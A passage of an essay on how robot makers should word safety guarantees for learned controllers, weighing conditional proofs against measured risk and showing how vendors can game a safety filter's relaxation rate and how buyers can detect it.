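Even a developer who supplies all eight elements has to decide whether to call the result a guarantee. The strictest rule would reserve the word for proofs about controllers that never relax their constraints. Kim leans toward this rule, insisting that penalties alone cannot support a claim that the machine stays in its safe set. The argument for it is that ordinary readers assume a guarantee is unconditional, and few look for the conditions.

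Relaxing a constraint is only one of the things that can void a safety proof. A strict filter with a valid barrier function still depends on working brakes, and as Li and colleagues put it, every operational guarantee rests on assumptions. No real machine could have a guarantee if conditional claims were excluded. If only relaxed filters were excluded, a strict filter with untested brakes would qualify, but a relaxed filter with a proved limit on how far it can exceed its constraints would not.

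Conditional guarantees are normal in research on learned controllers. Schoellig and colleagues list the main families of methods, with the prior knowledge each needs, how it accounts for its own errors, and the guarantees it can provide. One family fits a model from chosen building blocks and can satisfy constraints with a stated probability, but it becomes overconfident if those building blocks are wrong. For reinforcement learning without a model of the machine, they list the guarantees as "none intrinsic".

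Accepting conditions is risky because a developer can choose one that never fails. For example, a guarantee might apply to whatever widened limit the controller needs, and some widened limit always works. Li and colleagues require an assumption that could be either true or false. "The slack is zero" meets this requirement, but "the slack is as large as necessary" does not because it is always true.

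Others would drop proofs from the public claim and report only measured risk. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with learned components, defines safety as "keeping risks within stated limits" and treats it as something to measure rather than assume. Measurement has the advantage of capturing failures from every cause, including ones that nobody thought to list as an assumption, but it is much weaker on rare events and new conditions. The robot's 1,000 runs without contact are compatible with a true rate of one contact in every 400 runs, and they are little evidence of how it would perform in a warehouse with narrower aisles.

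A single risk figure can also hide a limit that the machine breaks whenever a certain situation arises. Koopman (2025), in *What’s Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, argues for treating safety as satisfying several constraints instead of optimising risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that industry standards concentrate on hazards that engineers have already identified, and carry over assumptions from vehicles with a human supervisor. This criticism applies to proofs as much as to measured rates. For example, a theorem about a robotaxi's distance to obstacles does not cover the case where the robotaxi is stationary and blocking an ambulance.

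Conditional proofs and measurements work better together than either does alone. If a proof is correct, the machine can break its constraint only when one of the conditions fails, so

rate of violations ≤ rate at which a condition fails.

For the robot, the measured rates are 1.2% and 12%. The inequality also provides a check. If the ceiling cameras had recorded a violation in a run where the filter always had an acceptable action, that would have meant either that an unmonitored assumption had failed or that the proof was wrong, and the company would have had to find out which.

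The most defensible practice is to use "guarantee" only in a sentence that also states its main condition, and to publish how often that condition failed. The word still does not belong in this robot's advertisement, because a condition that fails in about one run in eight is too important for a slogan to leave out.

### Length, gaming and candour

The table for the robot is far longer than the slogan, and few buyers will read it. But a developer can put a short version first:

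"Starting from rest, the robot does not move while a person is within half a metre, provided that the floor, load, brakes and scanner are as specified and nobody steps into view too close for it to stop in time. Somebody did so in 12% of test runs, and the robot braked fully, but in 1.2% of all runs it was still moving when the person was half a metre away."

This takes about 20 seconds to read, and an engineer who wants the braking rate can turn to the table. Makers of autonomous vehicles are used to much longer documents, since the first edition of UL 4600 ran to 281 pages. A short version must keep the main condition and the unit of each rate, because these change the meaning of everything else.

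A more serious problem is that once buyers compare relaxation rates, a developer can game the rate by lowering it without making the robot safer. For example, the developer could set the filter's assumed walking speed for people to 0.5 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. The safe distance at full speed would fall from 3.46 m to 2.25 m, and the filter would run out of acceptable actions less often. But the robot would also start braking later, so it would violate its real constraint more often. A developer can also lower the rate by ignoring small amounts of slack or by testing in empty aisles.

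The full statement makes such tricks easier to spot. A safety officer can compare the assumed walking speed in the table with how fast people in the warehouse actually walk, and the ceiling cameras count violations regardless of the filter's assumptions. A relaxation rate that falls while violations rise is a warning sign. Fixing the definitions and test conditions before the tests would prevent most of the remaining tricks. The slogan's single percentage is open to all the same tricks, and a reader could not detect them from that number alone.

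The hardest objection to answer is that full statements put the developers who write them at a disadvantage. A rival with an identical robot could advertise 99.99% without mentioning emergency stops, and a hurried buyer would choose the rival. Researchers face a similar incentive, because someone who reads only abstracts may be more impressed by the "zero constraint violations" that Kushwaha and Biron withdrew than by their corrected results.

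A company cannot remove this penalty alone, but a buyer can by asking every supplier for the same three counts: all runs, runs with any relaxation, and runs with a violation that independent sensors measured. The rival would then have to report 1,000, 120 and 12 as well. Small customers may lack the leverage to insist on this, which is a good reason for the unfinished European standards to require these counts from every supplier.
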